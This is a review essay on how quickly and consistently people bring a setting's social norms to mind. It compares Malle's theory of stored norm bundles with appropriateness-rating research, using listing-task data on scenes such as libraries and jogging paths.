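# How quickly and how consistently people bring to mind the norms of a setting

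## Norms, settings and the claim to be tested

Social norms are a community's informal rules about how to act in particular circumstances. Someone whose phone rings in a quiet library follows several of them without being told. They hurry to silence it, whisper to the caller, and walk outside before continuing in a normal voice. The example comes from *Teaching Robots “Manners”* (2017), in which DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced the results of a project on how people hold norms in mind and how robots might do the same. The psychologist Bertram Malle led the work at Brown University. According to DARPA's programme manager, Reza Ghanadan, people seem to have an enormous number of norms, of which only a relevant few become active in any one situation.

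The agency added that this happens extremely quickly, and Ghanadan's reason was that ordinary people spot a violation very fast. That is weaker support than it seems, because someone who winces at a loud voice in the reading room may have had "be quiet" in mind since the front door, or may have thought of it only when they heard the voice. Experiments are needed to test how quickly people bring the norms of a setting to mind and how consistently different people think of the same ones.

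### What a norm is

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) gives the definition of a norm that Malle's group uses. A norm is an instruction to do, or not do, something in a given context, provided that enough members of the community follow it and demand that the others follow it too. Getting in line to order coffee is a norm. Putting milk in the coffee is only a widespread preference, because people don't demand it of one another. Values such as fairness or freedom cover a much wider range of acts and contexts than norms do.

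This definition doesn't include punishment. Violations often bring criticism or worse, but Malle and colleagues point out that a community might have a norm that it never needed sanctions to uphold. A norm also doesn't have to be a law or a serious moral matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* counts rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk as norms, along with rules about theft and promises.

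Norms come in three types. Prescriptions cover what people are supposed to do (lower their voices in the library), permissions cover what they are allowed to do (read the newspapers), and prohibitions cover what they are not allowed to do (take a call at the desk). Permissions fit the definition a little awkwardly, because they don't instruct anyone to do anything. Researchers include them anyway, which helps because much of what people know about a place is what they may do there. Prescriptions and prohibitions also vary in strength, from acts a community merely suggests or frowns on to acts it requires or forbids.

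The two conditions in the definition, that people follow the instruction and that they demand it, correspond to an older distinction. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) separated descriptive norms, what most others do, from injunctive norms, what most others approve or disapprove of. They argued that the two sometimes work against each other, as in an experiment where they put handbills in students' mailboxes and recorded how many the students dropped on the mailroom floor. Students dropped the most when handbills already covered the floor, fewer when it was spotless, and fewest when it was clean except for one half-eaten piece of watermelon. A littered floor is evidence that people litter there, although hardly anyone approves of it, whereas a single piece of rubbish on a clean floor draws attention to the rule against littering.

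Strictly, then, a descriptive norm alone is not a norm in Malle's sense, because it lacks the demand. In ordinary life the two usually occur together. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, had people judge 150 combinations of an act and a situation, such as laughing out loud in a library, in a survey that covered 90 societies. They asked separately how common and how appropriate each combination was. The average ratings correlated at 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A correlation that high makes it hard to tell which kind of belief a person is drawing on.

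*The Silence of the Library* (Aarts and Dijksterhuis, 2003) reports a small survey in which 66 undergraduates saw a picture of a library and said how silent they were in libraries, what the people who mattered to them thought they should do, and what they believed the majority did. Their beliefs about what those people thought they should do predicted how silent they said they were. Beliefs about the majority's behavior did not reliably improve the prediction once the researchers accounted for the other answers. The evidence is limited because the students were reporting on themselves and almost all gave similar answers, which left little variation for any belief to explain.

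Most of the evidence on how people judge settings concerns injunctive norms, meaning what people think should happen there. Experimenters ask what one is "supposed to" do in a place, or how "appropriate" an act would be there. The answers don't show whether people act on these norms.

### Why the name of a place may not be enough

A setting is a recognisable kind of place or occasion, such as a library or a job interview. A context is everything that a norm's application depends on, including the setting. Malle and colleagues also list the time of day, the type of event, who is present and in what role, and the role of the person who has to act.

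Role is the easiest of these to see. In a restaurant, waiters are expected to clear other people's tables, but customers are not. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) asked people to look at a picture of a scene and type the norms that apply there. Before each picture, they showed a sentence that gave the participant a role, such as farm worker for a picture of a vegetable harvest. They had to specify the role because the scene left it open.

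Goals matter too. Aarts and Dijksterhuis describe a person who passes the library on the way to the cafeteria. That person recognises the library but has no reason to speak more softly. Events can also change what behaviour is appropriate in a place. Shouting is inappropriate in most rooms, but Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023) note in *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* that it helps everyone when somebody has to warn them of a threat.

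No theory yet specifies where one context stops and the next begins. Malle and colleagues (2021) call this one of the thorniest problems in cognitive science and say that nobody yet knows how people manage it. There are at least two possible explanations. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil set out a pair of candidate models in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (2015), and the group gave a version of them in 2019. In that version, a person may gather enough features to conclude "this is a library" and then have all the library norms available. Alternatively, single features, such as a chair, somebody else's phone or a person giving a speech, may each bring up their own norms without the person ever deciding what kind of place it is. The right set of norms would still come to mind, because the features of a lecture hall, for example, tend to occur together. If the second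 explanation is correct, "the norms of a setting" is a useful phrase for researchers but need not match anything in people's heads.

### Three claims that can come apart

The idea that people "just know" how to behave in a library runs together three claims:

- The norms come to mind fast.
- Different people bring the same norms to mind.
- The norms are specific to that setting.

A norm can come to mind quickly, be widely agreed on, or be specific to a setting without having the other two properties. A lifelong churchgoer and a visitor from another denomination may both be sure at once when to kneel, yet disagree about when that is. Their norms come to mind quickly and are tied to the setting, but they aren't shared. A newcomer at a concert may need a moment to work out whether to clap between movements and then do what everyone else does, so people agree on the norm even though it comes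 to mind slowly for the newcomer. "Don't hit anyone" comes readily to nearly everyone but depends very little on the setting.

Each claim therefore needs its own test. For speed, a response time in seconds shows very little by itself, because there is no agreed line between knowing something at once and working it out quickly. It is more useful to compare how long people take to confirm different norms. If they took just as long to confirm a norm that belongs to the scene in front of them as one that belongs somewhere else, there would be no reason to think that the scene had made its own norms easier to bring to mind. The claim would also be weaker if people thought of the norms only after somebody had asked about them.

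Some kinds of disagreement about a setting's norms would count more heavily than others against the claim that people agree on them. Two people who type whatever norms occur to them can produce quite different lists and still accept every item on each other's. A short or unusual list may only mean that a norm seemed too obvious to write down. It would be stronger evidence against the claim if people gave opposite answers when an experimenter asked them directly about a particular act.

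Specificity fails if the same norms turn up in many settings. The result depends heavily on which settings the researcher compares. A beach, a boardroom and a library have little in common, so their norms will look very specific. Eight restaurants would share much more, although Malle and colleagues maintain that formal and informal restaurants still have different sets of norms. A norm can also apply in a setting without being listed for it. For example, "don't steal" applies on a jogging path, but few people asked about the path's norms would write it.

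### How response times bear on memory

Nobody can observe a norm becoming active in someone's memory, so psychologists infer it from how long people take to respond. The inference relies on priming, in which perceiving one thing briefly makes related things easier to recognise. For instance, people who have just read "bread" recognise "butter" as a word sooner than people who have just read "nurse". The usual explanation is that reading "bread" has already made "butter" more accessible in memory, so recognising it takes less work. A norm is activated when something a person perceives makes it more accessible in this way, before anyone asks about it.

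Aarts and Dijksterhuis applied this to the library. Some participants looked at a picture of a library and others at a picture of an empty railway platform. Everyone then did a word recognition task, in which strings of letters appear on a screen and the person decides as quickly as possible whether each one is a real word. If the picture of the library activates the norm of silence, people who saw it should be faster to recognise words related to silence. The method is useful because the task includes no questions about norms that could themselves bring the norm to mind.

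In the other method, a person sees a scene and the name of an act, and answers yes or no to a question such as "Are you supposed to do this here?" Malle and colleagues reason that if the scene has already activated its norms, the person only has to match the act to one of them, and can quickly answer "yes." If the act belongs to some other scene, the person has to retrieve and consider it before answering.

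Every response time includes the time it takes to read the phrase and press a key, so only differences between response times are informative. (Malle's group discarded all answers under 400 milliseconds, reasoning that nobody could read and choose that fast.) A difference can also have more than one cause. People answer clear questions quickly, such as whether to keep your voice down in a library, and they can do so either by remembering the answer or by working it out on the spot. A fast "yes" therefore fits the idea that the norm was already active, but it does not by itself rule out a fast judgement.

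### Two views of where the answer comes from

That ambiguity matters because two quite different accounts describe what people are doing. In the first, which Aarts and Dijksterhuis share in outline with Malle's group, people store norms in memory together with the settings where they apply, and recognising a setting brings its norms to mind. The second account comes from studies where people rate how appropriate an act is in a given situation. It holds that people judge acts by a few general concerns: whether the act is inconsiderate to others, whether it is vulgar, and whether it makes sense for the person doing it. In this account, the setting matters because a loud laugh that disturbs a room full of readers bothers nobody at a party.

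The people who hold these views have mostly not argued with each other. The 2021 paper by Malle and colleagues cites none of the studies of appropriateness ratings, and Eriksson and colleagues (2023) cite neither Malle nor Aarts. The accounts therefore have to be contrasted by what they predict. If people depend on stored norms, the norms of a familiar setting should be ready before any question arises, and people should be at a loss in a truly unfamiliar setting. If people work from general concerns, they should cope with an unfamiliar setting nearly as well as with a familiar one, as long as they can tell who would mind and why.

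Neither group holds its view in so pure a form. Eriksson and colleagues expect two processes: people judge an act directly by its effects on others and on the person doing it, and they learn from other people what is appropriate. They insist only that some of the judging is direct, so someone who has learned that libraries are quiet could rely on memory from then on. Malle's group has a theory of how norms are organised and retrieved in memory, which leaves open why libraries came to have a norm of silence.

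The wider field has not settled the matter either. In *I Know I Should*, the outline of a 2025 symposium, Leibo, Levine and colleagues say it is still unclear whether competence with norms comes from general-purpose learning or from mechanisms dedicated to norms. That is a slightly different question, since either could store norms for particular settings in memory. In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, Westra and Andrews doubt that there is a single answer. They think the mechanisms behind norms most likely vary between norms and between people. The same person might then remember that libraries are quiet but have to work out on the spot whether a phone call is all right in a half-empty launderette.

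## The view that a setting calls up its own stored norms

People know far more norms than they could check one by one before each action. In 2019 Malle and colleagues described this as a problem for robots, because a machine that compared each possible action with every norm in its memory would soon have too much to compute. They suggested limiting the search to the norms of the current context, and mainly to its prescriptions, which are few enough to manage and safe to act on. Two years later Malle and colleagues proposed that human memory works in a similar way, tying a bundle of norms to each context so that recognising the context makes the bundle available.

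### How the bundles would work

The group had general reasons to expect this. People are very good at learning and remembering things in connection with a particular context, and the 2021 paper cites research in which even infants learned rules that held in one context and not in another. The theory also explains something that concern for other people does not obviously explain. Someone standing behind a library bookshelf keeps the noise down even if nobody else is around. Malle and colleagues' explanation is simply that the norm in libraries is to be quiet. (A sceptic could reply that the person can't be sure of being alone.)

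The 2019 paper suggests recognising a context by adding up whatever features are present and choosing the context they make most likely. A fixed list of features wouldn't work, since some libraries have a café and others have hardly any books on view. In an artificial agent, norms could also help identify the context. A few salient objects or people might activate a few norms, and because few contexts share those norms, they would narrow down the possibilities. The likely context would then activate the rest of its norms, which the agent could check against what people are doing.

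Malle and colleagues picture the norms in a bundle as a network, with strong or widely shared norms at the core and weaker ones at the periphery. A link between two norms represents how likely they are to become active together. They expect the norms for a particular context to form a tight cluster, with a few norms connecting one cluster to another. This network would have to differ from the one that links words by meaning, because "table" and "chair" are close in meaning, but people are expected to eat at one and sit on the other.

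The theory treats prescriptions and prohibitions differently. A prescription gives people something to do when they arrive, whereas a prohibition only rules something out, and a library has countless things one must not do. It would be wasteful if seeing a place brought to mind bans on acts that nobody there had thought of. Malle's group therefore expected prohibitions to come to mind mainly when a person considers the act in question. In their example, some beaches permit nudity, so others need an explicit rule against it, but no beach needs a rule against murder. However, the 2021 paper also suggests that prohibitions might be the norms most closely associated with a place, because bad things tend to affect people more strongly than good ones.

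### From kinds of places to norms

The method for testing these ideas came from research on how people classify places. *The geo domain* (Falcinelli, Fini and colleagues, 2024), a review of how people think about geographical categories, summarises a 1983 study of everyday scenes by the psychologists Tversky and Hemenway. US students received photographs and verbal descriptions of scenes and listed the attributes, parts and activities they considered appropriate for each one. The scenes came at three levels of generality, from broad ("indoor" and "outdoor") to intermediate ("school" and "beach") to specific ("elementary school" and "lake beach").

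Students listed far more for a school or a beach than for the broadest categories, but little more for an elementary school or a lake beach. Psychologists call this middle level the basic level. When people named photographs of scenes or filled gaps in sentences, they also preferred basic-level words, even where a broader or narrower word would have fitted. This suggests that a set of norms could plausibly be attached to a basic-level category such as a library, rather than to buildings in general or branch libraries in particular.

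Tversky and Hemenway took their results as evidence about how people categorise scenes. Malle and colleagues believe that the lists of activities are also evidence about norms, because the students were choosing what was appropriate. That is open to doubt, since an activity can be appropriate to a place simply because the place is for it. *Visual scenes are categorized by function* (2016) compared how people sorted scenes, in over five million trials, with the predictions of several theories, and concluded that people sort scenes by the actions possible there. If so, thinking of cooking may be part of recognising a kitchen, and people do not demand that others cook there.

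### The listing task

Malle's group kept the pictures but asked people to list norms instead. *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) reported some of the results, and the 2021 paper analysed them more fully. The 2017 paper reports 100 participants, and the 2021 paper reports 119 after exclusions, with the same scenes, questions and time limit. All of them came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and their average age was about 35.

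The researchers began with 40 places typical of contemporary culture. They kept only public ones, because these were the most likely to have shared norms, and balanced places of work against places of recreation and natural places against built ones. They also wanted scenes that were familiar, easy to photograph and distinct from each other. This left eight, in two sets of four:

- a vegetable harvest, a jogging path, a restaurant and a public restroom
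- a cave, a beach, a boardroom and a library

Each participant saw one set of four scenes in random order. A sentence stating the participant's role appeared for two seconds, followed by the picture and a question. One group answered "What are you supposed to do here?" for all four scenes, another "What are you allowed to do here?", and a third "What are you not allowed to do here?" Participants had up to 60 seconds per scene to type as many answers as they could. Two coders merged answers that meant nearly the same thing, such as "be quiet" and "be silent", but kept "serve customers" apart from "deliver food" because these could be different norms.

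People typed 6.11 norms per scene on average. Those listing prescriptions produced 6.37, those listing permissions 7.03, and those listing prohibitions 4.95. The gap between prescriptions and prohibitions was fairly large compared with the differences between individuals (0.66 standard deviations), and it wasn't because prohibitions took more words to write. The difference between prescriptions and permissions could easily have been due to chance.

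People gave two thirds of their answers in the first 30 seconds, and most stopped before the minute was up. They listed about four norms in that first half minute, or roughly one every seven seconds, including typing. People clearly had no trouble thinking of norms, but these times are much too coarse to show whether the norms were already in mind when the question appeared.

### What people listed for the library and the jogging path

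Sarathy and colleagues published the seven most common permissions for two of the scenes. "Position" is an act's average place in the lists of the people who mentioned it, so a position of 1 would mean that all of them typed it first.

| Scene | Permitted act | Share of people | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Library | reading | 84% | 2.1 |
| Library | studying | 68% | 1.8 |
| Library | sitting | 47% | 3.1 |
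| Library | checking out books | 47% | 4.4 |
| Library | using computers | 32% | 5.3 |
| Library | learning | 32% | 6.0 |
| Library | being quiet | 32% | 7.5 |
| Jogging path | walking | 87% | 1.4 |
| Jogging path | running | 87% | 1.9 |
| Jogging path | jogging | 53% | 4.8 |
| Jogging path | talking | 53% | 5.1 |
| Jogging path | listening to music | 33% | 4.3 |
| Jogging path | biking | 27% | 4.7 |
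| Jogging path | looking at birds | 27% | 6.2 |

These percentages come from small groups. The library figures match a group of 19 people and the jogging figures a group of 15, so one person changes a percentage by five to seven points. Six people gave "being quiet" as an answer.

Silence, the standard example of a library norm, comes last in the table, but these people were listing what is allowed, and being quiet in a library is something one is supposed to do. Most of the entries are things that people commonly do in libraries and on paths. Joggers may look at birds, for example, but nobody requires them to. Such entries count as norms only because the question used the word "allowed".

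Prescriptions are a better test, because a norm by definition includes a demand. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020), an average of 77% of people named the most common prescription for a scene. Agreement fell quickly after the most common prescription. Over the ten most common norms for each scene, agreement averaged 37% for prescriptions, 38% for permissions and 27% for prohibitions.

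### Why the order of the answers only hints at structure

If people typed their answers in random order, the average position would be 4.2 for the library and 4.6 for the jogging path. Reading, studying, walking and running all came much earlier. Across the ten most common norms for every scene and all three norm types, the number of people who listed a norm correlated at −0.26 with how late they listed it. Widely shared norms therefore tended to come earlier, as expected if each bundle has a core that people recall before the periphery.

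The correlation is weak, though, accounting for about 7% of the variation in position, and the table has exceptions. For example, fewer people mentioned listening to music than jogging, but they mentioned it earlier. The same pattern could also arise without a network. If each norm had its own strength in memory and no links to the others, the strongest would still come first and appear in the most lists. Someone working out norms on the spot would probably also start with the most obvious ones, which would be obvious to other people too.

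Differences in list length could also produce some of the correlation. If a person types only three answers, none can come later than third. If short lists consist mostly of common norms, and rare norms appear mainly in long lists, the common norms will have earlier positions on average even if everyone types their answers in random order.

The 2019 paper shows library prescriptions as a network, but the researchers built it from the answers of a whole sample of people, so a cluster in the network may not exist in any one person's memory. Better evidence would come from individuals, for instance if typing one norm made a person think of a particular second norm sooner. Malle and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that they had no direct evidence of structure beyond the correlation, and left open whether norms are linked to each other at all.

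### How specific the lists were

The 2021 paper measured context specificity using the ten most common norms of each type for each of the eight scenes, or 80 norms per type. A norm counted as unique if it was in the top ten for only one scene.

| Norm type | Unique to one scene, out of 80 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prescriptions | 70 | 87.5% |
| Permissions | 66 | 82.5% |
| Prohibitions | 39 | 48.8% |

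The ten prescriptions that were not unique formed five pairs, each shared by two scenes. Prohibitions overlapped much more, and one of them appeared in the lists for five scenes. On average, a prohibition turned up in 1.05 other scenes and a prescription in 0.125. (The 2020 chapter gives 37 unique prohibitions, but its own breakdown of the rest adds up to 80 only if there were 39.)

The percentages depend on how many answers are counted per scene and how the coders group them. An early analysis by Malle's group put the share of unique prescriptions at 95%. The 2017 paper used the top seven permissions per scene and stricter rules for merging answers, and only 5 of 56 permissions appeared in more than one scene. One was walking, which people listed for both the cave and the jogging path. The coders treated "listening" in the boardroom and "listening to music" on the path as different acts,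 which seems right, but finer distinctions between acts generally mean that fewer appear in more than one scene.

As the stored-norms view predicts, people looking at different scenes listed almost entirely different prescriptions and permissions. Prohibitions fit the view less well, because about half of them recurred across scenes. Malle and colleagues had given a reason to expect this, so it doesn't count against their theory, but it does limit the theory's scope. If a setting mainly brings prescriptions and permissions to mind, then a different explanation is needed for how people know at once that they must *not* do something there, before anyone has considered doing it.

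There are two reasons to be cautious about even the high figures. First, some acts are unique to a setting because they are physically impossible elsewhere. Nobody can check out books in a cave, so that act would be unique to the library even if people had no norms. When the researchers chose acts from other scenes for the timed recognition task, they had to leave out some that were too implausible anywhere else, such as checking out books in a public bathroom. Acts that people could perform in several places are more informative. Second, people in the timed task accepted about half of the prescriptions that came from other scenes, so many of the "unique" norms apply more widely than the lists suggest.

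The second is the role. The restaurant scene was about serving, and someone told to imagine being a waiter will list a waiter's duties, which differ from a farm worker's as much because of the job as because of the place. The experiment therefore measured how specific norms are to a setting and role together, and it doesn't show how much the setting contributes alone. Comparing waiters with customers in the same restaurant would help to separate the two.

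### Whether people listed norms or something else

One objection to the listing task is that people may have typed whatever the picture made them think of, or what they would like to do in the setting, rather than its norms. A photograph of a library suggests reading, whether or not anyone has a norm about it.

Malle and colleagues addressed both possibilities in a second, larger study, which the 2021 paper summarises briefly. It had 120 people per norm type and gave them 30 seconds per scene. Some participants listed what they would want to do in the scene, and others listed what came to mind. The wishes overlapped with the prescriptions but were clearly distinguishable from them, although the paper gives no figure for the difference. The associations were very different from the prescriptions. For the restaurant, only one of the ten most common prescriptions matched any of the ten most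 common associations in content.

The study also varied the wording of the norm questions. "Not allowed" contains a negation, which takes longer to process and might have made prohibitions harder to list. When the question used "forbidden" instead, people still listed fewer prohibitions than prescriptions, agreed on them less and repeated them more across scenes. Prescriptions showed the same patterns whether the question used "should", "obligated" or "required".

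The original experiment also suggests that people were paying attention to the question. Everything people are supposed to do in a place is also allowed there, so the two lists could have been identical. But 37.5% of the ten most common prescriptions for a scene were missing from its ten most common permissions, and for the top five prescriptions the figure was 50%. With around 20 people per group, some of that difference would arise by chance.

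So people don't simply ignore the question and type their first associations. Malle and colleagues conclude that the task draws out "genuine norm representations", but the comparison can't establish that. People asked what comes to mind can name anything, including objects, moods and memories, while people asked what one is supposed to do tend to name acts. The two lists may therefore differ because one is full of nouns like "food" and the other of verbs like "serve". Asking which *acts* come to mind would have been a closer comparison.

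The most important comparison missing from the study is with typical behaviour, since no group was asked "What do people usually do here?" In their 1984 paper on objects and their parts, Tversky and Hemenway divided a restaurant meal into being seated, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. These steps describe what usually happens, but a customer asked what they are supposed to do would probably give much the same list. Eriksson and colleagues found that behaviour common in a place is usually also judged appropriate there, so a person could do well in the listing task by remembering what normally happens and leaving out anything that seems wrong.

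The task also cannot show whether people retrieved the norms or worked them out, since participants were asked directly for norms and had a minute to think, which is plenty. Two of the scenes involved picking vegetables for a living and exploring caves. Few people can have spent much time doing either, yet participants listed at least 3.7 norms on average for every scene, according to the 2020 chapter. It is not obvious where a stored bundle of norms would have come from if they had no experience of the setting. Supporters of the theory could answer that people learn about farms and caves from films and conversation. They could also appeal to the version in which single features activate norms, since a crate of vegetables suggests filling it wherever it is. Both answers are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test with pictures of familiar things.

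### Eight scenes with little in common

The 2021 paper lists the choice of such distinct scenes among its limitations, but says that specificity "may have been lower" than it would be across eight different eating places. It seems more likely to have been higher.

The index counts a norm as unique only if it is missing from the other seven lists, so the score falls as the lists become more alike. Suppose the eight scenes were all restaurants seen by a customer. If six of the ten most common prescriptions, such as ordering from the menu and paying the bill, were the same everywhere, and each restaurant had four of its own, then 32 of the 80 (40%) would be unique. The researchers found 87.5% for their very different scenes. Tversky and Hemenway's results fit this pattern, because students listed little more for a lake beach than for a beach.

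The paper's next sentence suggests that the authors may have meant "higher". It points out that even restaurants differ in their norms, which makes sense as a reply to the worry that similar places would share most of theirs. The original wording could still make sense if people who saw four restaurants in a row started listing only the differences between them. But that would be an effect of showing the scenes together, and would be little evidence of how people store norms.

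The choice of scenes may also have affected prohibitions. None of the eight is especially dangerous, except perhaps the cave, and Malle and colleagues accept that risky places might bring more prohibitions to mind, with more agreement and specificity. A building site or a chemistry laboratory would be a fairer test of whether prohibitions are less tied to settings. For prescriptions, a harder test would compare places that look alike and allow the same acts but have different rules, such as a library reading room and a university common room. People can read, talk and eat in both, so any difference between the lists would have to come from what people think one should do there.

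## The view that people work out what is appropriate from a few general concerns

In an older line of research, people judge acts that they are given, whereas in the listing task they have to think of the acts themselves. Researchers draw up a grid of everyday acts and situations, and people rate how appropriate each act is in each situation, from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate. The grid includes many pairings that nobody would think to list, such as mumbling in an elevator or jumping at a family dinner. Few people can have learned a separate norm for each of these, so they plausibly work out at least some of the answers.

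### A grid of acts and situations

In *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior*, Price and Bouffard (1974) asked 52 undergraduates to rate, from 0 to 9, how appropriate 15 acts were in each of 15 situations. They took the acts from diaries that students had kept for a day. The acts included eating, reading, mumbling, belching and fighting, and the situations included a church, a bus, a job interview and the student's own room.

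A full grid lets researchers separate three influences on a rating: the act, the situation, and how well the two go together. Here is an invented example with two acts and two situations.

| | Park | Library | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Reading | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Average | 7.5 | 5 | 6.25 |

The average of all four ratings is 6.25. Running averages 4.5, which is 1.75 below that, and the library averages 5, which is 1.25 below. If only these two differences mattered, running in the library would score 6.25 − 1.75 − 1.25 = 3.25. Its actual rating is 1, which is 2.25 points lower. This difference of −2.25 is the interaction, the part of the rating that comes from doing this act in this place. By the same arithmetic, reading in the park would score 9.25, which is off the scale, and its interaction is also −2.25. The other two pairings each score 2.25 points higher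 than this method predicts.

Someone could get the first two parts right while knowing very little. They can know that running is generally less acceptable than reading without knowing anything about libraries, and that libraries are strict without having any opinion on running. They couldn't work out from either fact that a library is a worse place than a park to run but a better place to read. Only this interaction requires them to know how a particular act fits a particular place.

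Researchers compare the sizes of the parts by squaring them and averaging over the grid. In the example this gives 3.06 for acts, 1.56 for situations and 5.06 for the interaction, or 32%, 16% and 52% of the total variance. In Price and Bouffard's much larger grid, all three accounted for substantial shares. Eriksson and colleagues (2023) point out that differences between raters mattered less.

A substantial interaction between act and place means that people are doing more than rating some acts as bad and some places as strict. Both views predict this interaction, so it doesn't help to choose between them. One person may remember that running isn't allowed in libraries, while another may reason that running is noisy and that people in a library are trying to concentrate. Both would rate running in a library very low.

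The interaction between acts and situations may also be simpler than 225 separate facts. *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations* (Price, 1974) used a statistical analysis to sort situations into four groups with similar ratings, and acts into another four. Some groups of acts were uniquely appropriate in certain groups of situations. A person who knew which kind of act suits which kind of situation would need to know only 16 combinations. That would make norms easier to store, but one would also expect this pattern if the acts in a group bother people for the same reason.

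### How strict a situation is

Price and Bouffard proposed that situations differ in "situational constraint", meaning how narrow a range of acts people judge appropriate in them. In the invented grid, the library is more constrained than the park because its average is lower. In a second study, they used different measurement methods with 42 new participants and found initial evidence that the concept was valid.

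An average is a rough measure of narrowness. A place where reading scores 9 and running scores 1 has the same average as a place where both score 5, although the range of acceptable acts is much clearer in the first. The average also depends on which acts the researchers chose. If they had added studying, writing and browsing, the library would have looked quite permissive.

Still, the averages seem to reflect differences between situations that people recognise. Gelfand and Lun, in *The culture of the situation* (2013), describe a 2011 study by Gelfand's group in which people in 33 nations rated 12 acts in 15 situations. The researchers also asked directly whether each situation had clear rules and whether people had to watch what they did there. The answers agreed closely with the scores from those ratings. Job interviews, funerals and libraries were among the most constrained situations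 in every country, and bedrooms, parks and parties were among the least. The order of the situations correlated at 0.95 on average between countries. For the eight situations also used in the 1974 study, the American order had hardly changed in more than 30 years (a correlation of 0.92).

Countries did differ in how strict their situations were overall. A public park was more constrained in Pakistan than in New Zealand, and a library more constrained in Japan than in Australia. Gelfand and Lun report that situations were stricter in nations that had faced more threats such as territorial conflict, disease and natural disasters, and they suggest that strictness helps people coordinate when coordination matters most. This is a correlation across 33 countries, some of which share a good deal of history, so other explanations are possible.

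Knowing how much a setting constrains behavior is knowledge about that setting, but it is very coarse. A visitor who knew only this about a funeral would know to be careful but not what to do there.

### Why some acts are worse almost everywhere

Eriksson and colleagues wanted to know why acts differ so much in their average ratings. In January 2023 they recruited 555 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They kept Price and Bouffard's 15 situations but expanded the list of acts to 37, which makes 555 pairings of act and situation (the match with the number of participants is a coincidence). Each person rated ten acts in five situations, which gave about 40 ratings per pairing, according to *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025).

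The participants then rated the acts without any situation attached. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each act was loud, was aggressive, took up space and was pleasurable. The researchers chose the first three qualities because they burden nearly any bystander, whatever that person's religion or politics. They included pleasure because they expected people to give some weight to what the person doing the act gets out of it.

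They combined the four answers by reversing the three negative ones and averaging all four, so a quiet, gentle, compact and enjoyable act scored close to 5. This index explained 62% of the variation in average appropriateness between acts. The table shows five of the 37 acts, with the index calculated from the published ratings.

| Act | Appropriateness (0–9) | Loud | Aggressive | Takes up space | Pleasurable | Index |
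| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fighting | 0.71 | 4.55 | 4.82 | 4.05 | 1.39 | 1.49 |
| Doing a jigsaw puzzle | 3.00 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 3.99 | 3.85 | 3.79 |
| Belching | 3.25 | 4.09 | 2.78 | 2.06 | 2.57 | 2.91 |
| Laughing | 6.82 | 4.25 | 1.88 | 1.61 | 4.66 | 3.73 |
| Drinking water | 7.70 | 1.66 | 1.23 | 1.69 | 4.19 | 4.40 |

The four simple questions explain a lot, but they don't cover oddness. Laughing and doing a jigsaw puzzle have nearly the same index, yet people rated laughing almost four points higher. A jigsaw bothers hardly anyone, but doing one on a date or at a job interview would be very odd.

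Another reason for caution is that calling a behaviour "aggressive" is already partly a moral judgement. Aggression was much more strongly related to appropriateness (−0.71) than loudness was (−0.36). People rated spitting 3.86 out of 5 for aggression, even though it need not be aimed at anyone, and they may have done so partly because spitting is unacceptable. Loudness and space are safer measures because people can judge them without knowing any norms.

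The result also concerns only each act's average rating across all 15 situations, which corresponds to the last column of the invented grid. It doesn't explain why running is fine in a park and not in a library. Eriksson and colleagues treat this as a minor limitation, writing that a situation's effect on ratings stays fairly constant from one act to another. They cite the 1974 study for this, but the claim is hard to reconcile with the substantial interaction in that study. They do show that the averages are stable. When they split the 15 situations at random into two sets, the acts' average ratings in the two sets correlated at between 0.83 and 0.92. But there could still be large interactions, because averaging over seven or eight situations tends to cancel them out.

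### What has changed since 1974

If people judge acts by their effects on bystanders, and care more about those effects than they used to, ratings should have fallen most for the acts that disturb people. Eriksson and colleagues tested this on 14 acts, all of Price and Bouffard's except sleeping. Most had become somewhat less acceptable, and ratings fell most for fighting and arguing. The index explained 64% of the differences in how much the ratings changed, and each one-point drop in the index went with an extra fall of about half a point. When the researchers separated costs to bystanders from pleasure, only the costs predicted the change.

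The researchers explain this by saying that people use these drawbacks as arguments. "Don't do that, it's disturbing people" can change somebody's mind, whereas hardly anyone defends an act by saying they enjoy it. This seems plausible, but the analysis has only 14 data points, one for each act, and fighting and arguing are both at the extreme end. The samples also differ, since the 1974 raters were all students and the 2023 raters were not. The researchers doubt that this matters much, because young and old people ranked the acts almost identically in 2023, as did people with and without degrees.

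### Concerns about an act in a particular situation

The Global Study of Everyday Norms came closer to testing the pairings themselves. This survey produced the 0.84 correlation between how common and how appropriate people think an act is. In 2023 and 2024, Eriksson and colleagues asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 acts in ten situations. The main results come from the 17,288 people in 71 societies who answered by the original deadline, but results for the full sample were similar.

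Participants rated appropriateness on a six-point scale. For a few pairings of an act and a setting, they also said what someone who disapproved would see as the main problem. They could answer that the act was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense, that there was some other problem, or that no one would disapprove. They generally chose "vulgar" for kissing in a job interview, "inconsiderate" for laughing out loud in a library, and "lacking in sense" for reading a newspaper at the movies. Considering whether an act makes sense might have helped people judge the jigsaw puzzle.

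The concerns differed widely in how much they depended on the situation. The act alone explained nearly all the variation in vulgarity, and only 9% depended on the situation, compared with 60% for inconsiderateness and 79% for lacking sense. Cursing is vulgar almost anywhere, but whether talking is inconsiderate depends on whether others are trying to listen to something else.

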